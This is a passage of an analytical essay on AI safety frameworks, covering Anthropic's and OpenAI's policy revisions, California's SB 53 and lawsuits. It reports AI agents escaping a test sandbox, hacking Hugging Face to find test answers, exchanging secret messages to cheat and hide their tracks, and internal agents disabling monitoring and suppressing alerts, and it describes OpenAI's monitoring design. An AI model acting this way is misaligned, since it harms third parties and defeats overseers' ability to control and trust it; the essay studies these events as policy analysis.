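Both situations involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It then promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic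 then promises to delay until it has caught up with their precautions.

Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model that it can't show to be safe, and a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful, so it hasn't promised to wait. If it went ahead, it would have to publish a report admitting the risk and explaining its decision. If the comparison with rivals played a major part in that decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, would have to approve the report.

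On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with the higher one. This comes close to the last-minute rewriting described in the circularity objection. In Anthropic's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold, so it didn't use the change to avoid that work.

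Anthropic kept amending the policy and had reached version 3.4 by July. Some changes made it stricter. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers and to request reviews itself. Another amendment that month clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, but didn't commit it to pausing. Under Braithwaite's model, an agency would have had to consider five versions in under five months. That is a lot of paperwork, but several changes were small enough to approve in a day, and ratification is meant for changes like version 3.0.

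### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. It also couldn't count on governments to restrain the others. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) complained that policymakers had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

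Anthropic had also found its own thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

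Some of the future safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that no one could currently achieve the security needed to stop the most capable governments from stealing model weights. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

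Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the people assessing the model had an incentive to conclude that it hadn't. Any strict rule that a company applies to itself has this problem. The usual solution is to have someone else do the assessment, but Anthropic mostly softened the consequences instead.

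Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought that it had broken its word. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if even Anthropic couldn't keep one.

The promise had always had exceptions. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, contained a much broader exception in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think that many people still believed the promise was binding, and they criticise Anthropic for not correcting them.

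Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to prefer it on balance. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and thought that admitting this was better than keeping a promise it wouldn't honour. That seems right, but even an unreliable promise to pause has some value, because a company that breaks it has to do so in public. Williams and Freund recognise this drawback. They expect that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying a release would cause much less alarm than an actual pause, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

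Anthropic's argument about competitors also supports a legal minimum standard. If competition makes it too hard for one company to be careful alone, a standard that binds all of them removes that difficulty, at least among companies subject to the law. The Responsible Scaling Policy accepts much of this reasoning. It says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. This would be very close to ratification, and SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, has no similar requirement.

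### Whether SB 53 was the cause

Fear of liability under SB 53 probably wasn't the main reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic had already placed its legal obligations in another document, so weakening this voluntary framework would have gained it little in court. A company worried mainly about fines would have weakened the legally binding one instead. Anthropic also began loosening the voluntary framework before SB 53 existed. It broadened its exception for competitors in October 2024, and the bill was still before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September 2025.

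This isn't conclusive, because a company that feared lawsuits would be unlikely to say so, and a broken promise in a voluntary policy can still support a claim of deception. But competition and the difficulty of the safeguards explain the change well enough without the law.

SB 53 seems to have influenced the form of Anthropic's promises. The company created a separate legal document to comply with the law. In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic also wrote that its new public but non-binding goals borrow from the transparency approach it had supported in legislation. Like SB 53, the voluntary policy now relies more on disclosure than on required safeguards.

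The effect on disclosure may even have been positive. Williams and Freund noted that the new risk reports contain roughly the information that companies must give regulators under SB 53 and the EU Code. Once a company has to prepare that information for officials, publishing most of it takes little extra work.

SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the framework Anthropic used to comply with it. The law would only have required the company to publish and justify the new text, and Anthropic did both at once. New York's repealed ban on unreasonably risky releases would have made more difference.

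A version of the promise still applies in Europe, because Anthropic signed the EU Code, which bars it from proceeding with a model that fails Anthropic's own criteria for acceptable risk. But Anthropic could try to write those criteria to take account of what its rivals have released.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI had added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company might change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set four conditions for such a change. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more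 protective level.

The idea behind this is sensible but has limits. If criminals can already get the same help with hacking from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI may prevent very little harm by refusing them. But a second unprotected model can still add to the danger, for example by reaching people who don't use the first or by being better at some part of an attack. OpenAI alone decides whether the added danger is "meaningful".

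The exception also means that one lax developer can lower the standards of every developer with a similar clause. Suppose Aldgate, the hypothetical strict developer, had one in its framework. When Bexley released its model after an afternoon of testing, Aldgate could cut its own testing from twelve weeks to one and still be more careful than Bexley. It wouldn't need to amend its framework, which already allowed the change, and California couldn't fine it for a breach unless it had ignored one of the clause's conditions.

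Anthropic's version 3.0 slightly offsets this with another commitment. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do equally well, but not to delay a model in the meantime.

The April 2025 revision, which came before California passed SB 53, loosened OpenAI's framework in other ways. It removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by OpenAI's explanation that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old one and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it criticized the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and concluded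 that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

### OpenAI's legal framework and the revision after July

OpenAI (2026) published its separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The date matters to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI released that model in February, when SB 53 probably covered the Preparedness Framework, unless the company had already designated another document.

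OpenAI says the governance framework meets "baseline legal requirements". Its legal department decides which updates are needed and oversees them, with input from other staff. The company "may" seek advice from outside experts. One would expect this wording from lawyers drafting a document that can lead to a fine, though a company's lawyers would surely supervise any legal filing.

The legal document is stronger in some respects. It has no exception for rivals, and it commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also covers harmful manipulation, a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. The EU Code requires signatories to assess that risk, so the law restored much of what OpenAI had removed. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it, so there is no threshold yet.

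Anthropic made a similar change. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of its voluntary policy removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 includes all of these, as does the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's next revision followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had already paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, isolated more of its research computers from the internet, and extended its monitoring.

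OpenAI's new monitoring uses detectors that check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security breach and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing being monitored.

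OpenAI changed its practice faster than its published framework. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* declared that a new model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, described further requirements, such as a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The company doesn't seem to have published a revised framework by then.

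That gap may exist partly because the company was rebuilding its systems. But SB 53 also gives it a reason to leave good practices out of the legal document. If OpenAI promised in that document to respond to every serious alert within 30 minutes, a response after 31 minutes could be a violation. A blog post that describes what the company "aims" to do carries much less legal risk, as long as it isn't misleading. Enforcement could therefore lead a careful company to promise less without becoming any less careful.

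### The price of a delay and the price of a breach

A rough calculation shows how much these penalties are likely to influence a large developer. Suppose its turnover is $20 billion a year, and its framework requires a test that would delay a new model by 30 days. Suppose also that the model would raise turnover by 10 per cent, or $2 billion a year, and that half of this would go on computing and other costs. The model would then earn $1 billion a year in profit, so the delay would cost about $82 million.

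If the developer skips the test, assume a 20 per cent chance that the state finds out and obtains the maximum penalty. (These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real chance of detection.)

| Item | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 30 days | $1 billion × 30/365 | $82 million |
| California, one violation | 20% × $1 million | $0.2 million |
| California, if each of 180 days of sales counts separately | 20% × $180 million | $36 million |
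| New York from 2027, counted the same way | 20% × ($1 million + 179 × $3 million) | $108 million |
| EU, maximum fine | 20% × 3% × $20 billion | $120 million |
| Reputation, if a scandal loses 1% of a year's turnover | 20% × half of $200 million | $20 million |

California's expected penalty for a single violation is less than the cost of two hours of delay. Better detection wouldn't help much, because even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would be less than the cost of nine hours of delay. Counting each day of sales as a separate violation would make the penalty much larger, but in California it would still be less than the cost of the delay. New York's higher fines for repeat violations would be enough to cover that cost if a court agreed to count violations by day and to treat each day after the first as a repeat.

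The EU's maximum fine is only just large enough to make waiting the cheaper choice. At the same odds, the Commission would have to fine the company at least 2 per cent of its turnover, and regulators don't usually start with the maximum. The Commission would also have to prove that the company breached the AI Act itself, not just its framework.

The difference grows with company size. If turnover tripled, the cost of the delay and the maximum European fine would also triple, while California's maximum fine would stay at $1 million per violation.

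In California, reputation could matter more than any fine. For reputation alone to justify the delay, a scandal would have to cost the company about 4 per cent of a year's turnover. That seems possible for a company that sells to banks or hospitals, and less likely for one whose customers mainly want the most capable model. The law can increase this cost, because customers will take an official finding more seriously than a campaign group's accusation.

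The same arithmetic applies to safeguards that run continuously. If the developer spends $2 billion a year on computing that it has promised to monitor, and monitoring adds 20 per cent to that spending, it spends about $1.1 million a day on monitoring. Switching monitoring off for one day would save slightly more than California's maximum fine for one violation.

Fines are therefore less likely to be driving companies to weaken their frameworks. An expected penalty of $200,000 gives a company little reason to redraft its framework. In Europe, where the fines are large, a company gains little by promising less, because Article 55 applies whatever the framework says. Companies are probably motivated more by fear of embarrassment, or of broader lawsuits like California's case against OpenAI.

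But in California a company can avoid both the delay and the penalty by amending its framework first, as Aldgate could have done. Raising the fines without restricting amendments would mostly make companies more careful to amend in time.

### How graders have scored the frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria. These cover whether the framework would keep risk low if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. A framework with strict promises that nobody can verify would therefore get mixed grades.

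Stelling and colleagues (2025) applied a much more detailed test in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and who is responsible for doing so. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent.

Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or looked systematically for risks it hadn't already thought of. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", but Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52 per cent.

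Low scores don't prove that the companies' models are dangerous. The criteria come from older industries, where engineers can often estimate the chance of an accident from past failures, and AI developers have much less data of this kind. The scores also measure what companies have written, so a company can raise its score by writing more, and good practices it leaves out don't count. OpenAI's monitoring after July, for example, wouldn't count until the company put it in a framework.

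### Whether frameworks became stricter, vaguer or more alike

The twelve frameworks date from before SB 53 took effect, so their scores are a baseline and can't show the law's effect. To measure that, someone would have to apply the same criteria to the 2026 versions and score the legal and voluntary documents separately. Anthropic would probably lose marks for removing its promise to pause and gain some for its reports on overall risk.

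For now, the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their legal documents cover more kinds of risk than their voluntary ones, because the laws list risks that the companies had dropped. But the wording on what the companies must do has mostly become looser. Anthropic used to define some safety levels by lists of required controls, but it found such lists "overly rigid" for future models and now recommends a "strong argument" instead. OpenAI's legal framework is also less specific about safeguards than its voluntary one.

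One exception is the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic clarified in its April amendments. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic corrected the wording without being threatened with a fine.

Frameworks may also become more alike, since companies are answering the same questions from the same regulators. METR has released a model framework, based mainly on the EU Code, that any company may copy without permission. A shared template could help weaker developers cover important subjects they would otherwise leave out. It could also produce documents that nobody at the company has thought about, like the oil companies' nearly identical spill plans. There is no public sign yet that a large developer has copied METR's text, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies still differ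 a good deal. Anthropic's promise to delay depends on whether its rivals are behind or careful, while OpenAI keeps its requirements until a rival releases something dangerous.

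## The Hugging Face break-in and the limits of California's law

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its most capable models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

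California's officials said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), though one might expect a law about AI models that escape their developers' control to cover it.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

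| Kind of incident | Harm required | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | Not met, with no reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Harm from a disaster of the size the law defines as catastrophic | Not met |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no reported injury |
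| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The break-in fell far short of a catastrophe as the law defines it, which for property damage means more than $1 billion. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that, according to Hugging Face, the agents had accessed only five of its customers' datasets. The $1 billion threshold is about a thirteenth of the $12.93 billion that Nvidia agreed in September to pay for the whole company, a price reported in CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

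The requirements that incidents cause actual harm came partly from late bargaining over the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments had narrowed some kinds of incident to include only those that result in harm.

The fourth kind is harder to rule out. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the exclusion covered OpenAI's test. That seems doubtful, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI. If the exclusion covered all misbehaviour during tests, it would exempt many of the cases developers are most likely to catch.

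OpenAI has better defences under the definition's other conditions. Escaping from a computer system doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone, although California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat and schemed to cover their tracks. Looking for the answers to a test is also far less serious than killing fifty people. But OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", the Los Angeles Times reported. The Attorney General could cite that as an admission that the risk was greater than OpenAI had thought.

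A later discovery fits the fourth kind better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI also sent the state an incident report, because California exempts such reports from its public records law.

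Two earlier texts would have covered the break-in more easily. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and New York's first RAISE Act both required developers to report a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no injury resulted. Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but by September he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, Pho reported. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", according to Mission Local.

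A duty to report would have added little in this case, since OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The duty matters more for incidents that companies keep to themselves. According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. Most of these may have been minor, and OpenAI says it hasn't identified another as severe as the break-in. But the state learned of the larger number only through an investigation that followed an attack the victim had noticed.

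### Whether OpenAI broke its own framework

A developer that fails to follow its safety framework violates SB 53 even if nobody is harmed. Whether OpenAI did so in July depends first on which document counts as its framework. By then, its framework under the law was the loosely worded Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI promises only "appropriate" precautions. A prosecutor would have to show that the precautions in July were not appropriate, and experts could disagree about that at length, as they do about whether a company's accounts are "true and fair".

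OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework is more specific, because it contains the misalignment safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. In that dispute, OpenAI argued that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It would find it very hard to say the same of the July agents, which carried out more than 17,000 actions over several days without human direction.

OpenAI could still argue that testing a model isn't deploying it. A developer has to test a model to find out how dangerous it is, so it can't sensibly need every safeguard for dangerous models before the first test. That argument is reasonable for a small test of an unfamiliar model, but it is weaker here because one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not new to the company, and about 700 agents allegedly joined the attack. SB 53 also requires a framework to cover risks from "internal use", including the risk of a model getting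 around oversight, and running hundreds of agents on the company's own computers is arguably internal use.

So OpenAI may well have broken its voluntary framework, but the case that it broke the one required by law is much weaker. No official seems to have publicly accused it of breaking either framework over the July test.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements might have been easier to use. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. If that assurance was false, it was arguably a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so Bonta had a reason to look for a law without that exception.

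### The laws officials used instead

Officials from other states acted first. On 3 August, fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also demanded that it stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely.

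That demand is understandable, but it conflicts with safety frameworks, because a developer that stops testing its models for hacking ability can't tell when one has crossed a threshold. The officials also didn't explain which privacy law OpenAI might have broken. They announced no lawsuit at the time, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026), and the coalition doesn't seem to have sued over the break-in by December 2026. At least eight states are suing OpenAI, but over alleged harm to children and other ChatGPT users.

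Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described a broader inquiry into security incidents involving the company's models.

Unlike the other state officials mentioned here, Bonta had a binding agreement with OpenAI as a ground for action. OpenAI signed it before he cleared the company's for-profit restructuring in 2025. Its security commitments included an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a report by Politico.

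This agreement is closer to Braithwaite's model than SB 53 is, because a public official could refuse his consent until the company's promises satisfied him. But it covers only one company, and it exists only because OpenAI needed Bonta's consent for something else. Press accounts of the lawsuit he filed on 16 November don't mention a breach of either the agreement or SB 53.

Bonta relied on two much older and broader kinds of law. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the "fraudulent" part generally requires only that a statement was likely to deceive the public. Public nuisance, the other claim, covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Since the agents' known victims are relatively few, the state also relies on possible future harm. It argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its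 social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against both OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, less than one maximum fine under SB 53. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

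The non-financial results may matter more. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, said a judge could order better monitoring and the case could produce a fuller account of what happened (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). SB 53 gives the Attorney General no general right to inspect a developer's records, so he may have to sue to get them. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other thin material (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

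Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the company broke California's anti-hacking law. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI's technology out of other people's computers. The nonprofit may struggle to show that OpenAI *intended* the access, and it admits that, as far as it knows, it was not hacked itself. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the whole industry. As of December, no court seems to have ruled on any of these claims.

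### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

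The first change would have covered the July break-in, since it doesn't require death or injury. It would also have set a minimum standard, at least for monitoring, that developers couldn't avoid through how they wrote their frameworks. But the definition fits the July incident rather closely. Shortly before disclosing the break-in, OpenAI reported that another of its models had escaped a test environment and posted to the website GitHub. That model might not have met the definition, because posting doesn't compromise anyone's confidential information. OpenAI's published request also didn't ask for outside audits, approval of frameworks or a limit on acceptable risk.

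Some people suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra costs could create a "moat" around established companies, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, when OpenAI wanted fewer state rules, it had itself warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not.

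Kimura's argument depends on which companies the new rules would cover. SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts most start-ups from its main duties, and a similar threshold in the new rules would exempt them too. The cost of monitoring also grows with how much computing a company does, so it would fall mainly on OpenAI and its large rivals.

A more plausible advantage for OpenAI is that the rule would make its large competitors pay for precautions OpenAI had already started to take. That selfish reason for supporting the rule isn't grounds for rejecting it, because one of the main purposes of a public minimum standard is to prevent careless companies from undercutting careful ones.

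The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended, so there was little chance of a quick amendment, and none seems to have passed by December. On 4 September the three lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws instead asked the companies to negotiate an industry-wide pact on the pace of development, verified by independent third parties, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The lawmakers said the pact wouldn't replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

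### A danger that frameworks treated as a precaution

Legislators wrote the definition of a critical safety incident, so they are responsible for its gaps. The duty to follow a framework could have covered the break-in without requiring an injury, but only if OpenAI had made a specific commitment about how it would run dangerous tests.

Safety frameworks mostly treat tests as a way to discover danger, not as a source of it. None of the ten matters in SB 53 is specifically about how a developer will contain a model during a test. Suppose Aldgate, the hypothetical strict developer, had promised in its framework to run hacking tests only on computers not connected to the outside world. If one of its agents reached the internet through a forgotten connection, Aldgate would have broken its framework, even if the agent did nothing there. If Bexley, its lax competitor, had made no promise about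 test environments, it would break no rule when its agents escaped.

A later incident at OpenAI shows how much enforcement depends on where a company publishes its commitments. In August OpenAI had given staff 30 minutes to rule out a serious alert or stop the activity, but it published this limit as an aim in a blog post, not in its legal framework. On 20 September an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours, according to California's complaint. If the limit had been in the framework, the Attorney General could have checked compliance by comparing the time of detection with the time the run stopped.

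Bonta's lawsuit depends only partly on OpenAI's promises. The nuisance and unfair-practices claims don't require a promise, but they do require the state to argue over what was unreasonable after the harm had begun. Braithwaite hoped precise rules would spare prosecutors this kind of case. The deception claim rests on OpenAI's own words, so a competitor that had never described its testing would be harder to sue for deception.

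An agency with the power to ratify frameworks might also have missed the danger, just as the offshore regulator missed the mistaken reference to walruses in BP's oil spill plan. But there had been some warning. KQED reported that in April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system after a researcher dared it to try, then found a way onto the open internet. Officials review a mine's roof plan at least every six months, but SB 53 required OpenAI to review its framework only once a year and let the company decide whether the Mythos escape was a reason to change it.

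## Whether a self-written rule is law, and whether these laws will stand

When California's Attorney General sues a developer under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, he enforces a text that no legislator wrote and no official approved. This can be described as private law-making, in which the state penalizes violations of rules that a company wrote, or as the state penalizing a company for breaking a public promise. American courts have long distrusted private law-making, so lawyers attacking SB 53 for a company would prefer the first description. Treating the framework as a promise raises fewer constitutional doubts, but the company decides how much to promise.

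### Law or promise

The table compares a safety framework with three other privately written texts on whom each one binds, who can change it and who agreed to it. One of the three is a coal industry code that the Supreme Court rejected in 1936.

| Text | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal code under a 1935 law | The whole industry, including producers who opposed it | A large majority of producers, with the miners' representatives | That majority |
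| Mine roof plan | The operator | The operator, with the agency's approval | The operator and the agency |
| Website privacy policy | The website's operator | The operator, at least for data it collects later | The operator, and users in a loose sense |
| Framework under SB 53 | The developer | The developer alone, if it publishes and justifies the change | The developer |

A framework looks much more like a promise than a law in two respects. Laws bind people who would rather not obey them, and those people can't repeal them at will. Braithwaite called the rules in his model "privately written and publicly ratified", but in California developers write the rules and the state doesn't ratify them.

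Consent is less clear. A developer chooses what its framework contains, but it must have one, and it can be fined for breaking it even if nobody was misled. On the other side, nobody accepted the promise. A party to a contract can ask for better terms before signing, but the people a dangerous model might harm, and the officials who represent them, have to take what the developer wrote. The framework is probably best described as a compulsory promise whose content the developer chooses.

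California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in also fits the view that a self-written rule is a promise. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it had proper safeguards. The state can argue that these assurances were misleading without claiming that OpenAI's policies were law.

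Still, a framework can change the legal position of other people. An engineer who reports a skipped test has legal protection partly because her employer promised to run that test. Frameworks might also affect rivals through negligence law, because courts consider industry custom when deciding whether a company was careful. If every other large developer promises six weeks of biology testing, a company that tests for an afternoon will have trouble showing that it was careful. But a company can follow industry custom and still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

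### The rule against private law-making

The leading American case on private law-making is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). It concerned a 1935 federal law that let producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners. Their agreement then bound the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the majority could regulate competitors whose interests might be opposed to its own. A large producer could, for example, vote for shorter hours because it knew that a smaller rival couldn't afford them.

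Congress tried again in 1937. This time boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates every quarter how much the fund will need. The challengers objected that the company's figures take effect automatically unless the commission acts within 14 days. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, because the company works under the commission, which keeps the power to decide.

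SB 53 gives no agency the final say over a framework, so it lacks the feature that saved the second coal law. But it avoids the main problem with the first, because a developer can't bind its rivals. If the hypothetical Aldgate promises twelve weeks of testing, its lax competitor Bexley can still test for only an afternoon. Only Aldgate has to follow Aldgate's framework, and it can amend that framework. A developer that challenged the law for giving it too much freedom would probably get little sympathy from a judge.

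The doctrine could cause more trouble for stricter schemes that rely on private auditors. In 2020 Congress let a private body write safety and doping rules for horse racing. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve the rules, but it could only check that they were consistent with the statute and couldn't change them for policy reasons. A federal appeals court struck the scheme down in 2022. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission power to modify the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law the following year.

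The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress that would require adequacy audits, could face a similar challenge. If a licensed private verifier could effectively stop a release because it thought the risk too high, the developer could argue that Congress had given a private company power over another company's business. Letting the Commerce Department overrule the verifier would make the law easier to defend. Braithwaite wanted a public agency to ratify rules mainly to keep them strict, but ratification also has this constitutional advantage.

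These federal cases mostly limit Congress. State legislatures are bound by their own constitutions, and also by the federal guarantee of due process when they give some private parties power over others. In *Eubank v. Richmond* (1912), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that let the owners of two-thirds of the property on a street decide how far back their neighbours had to build.

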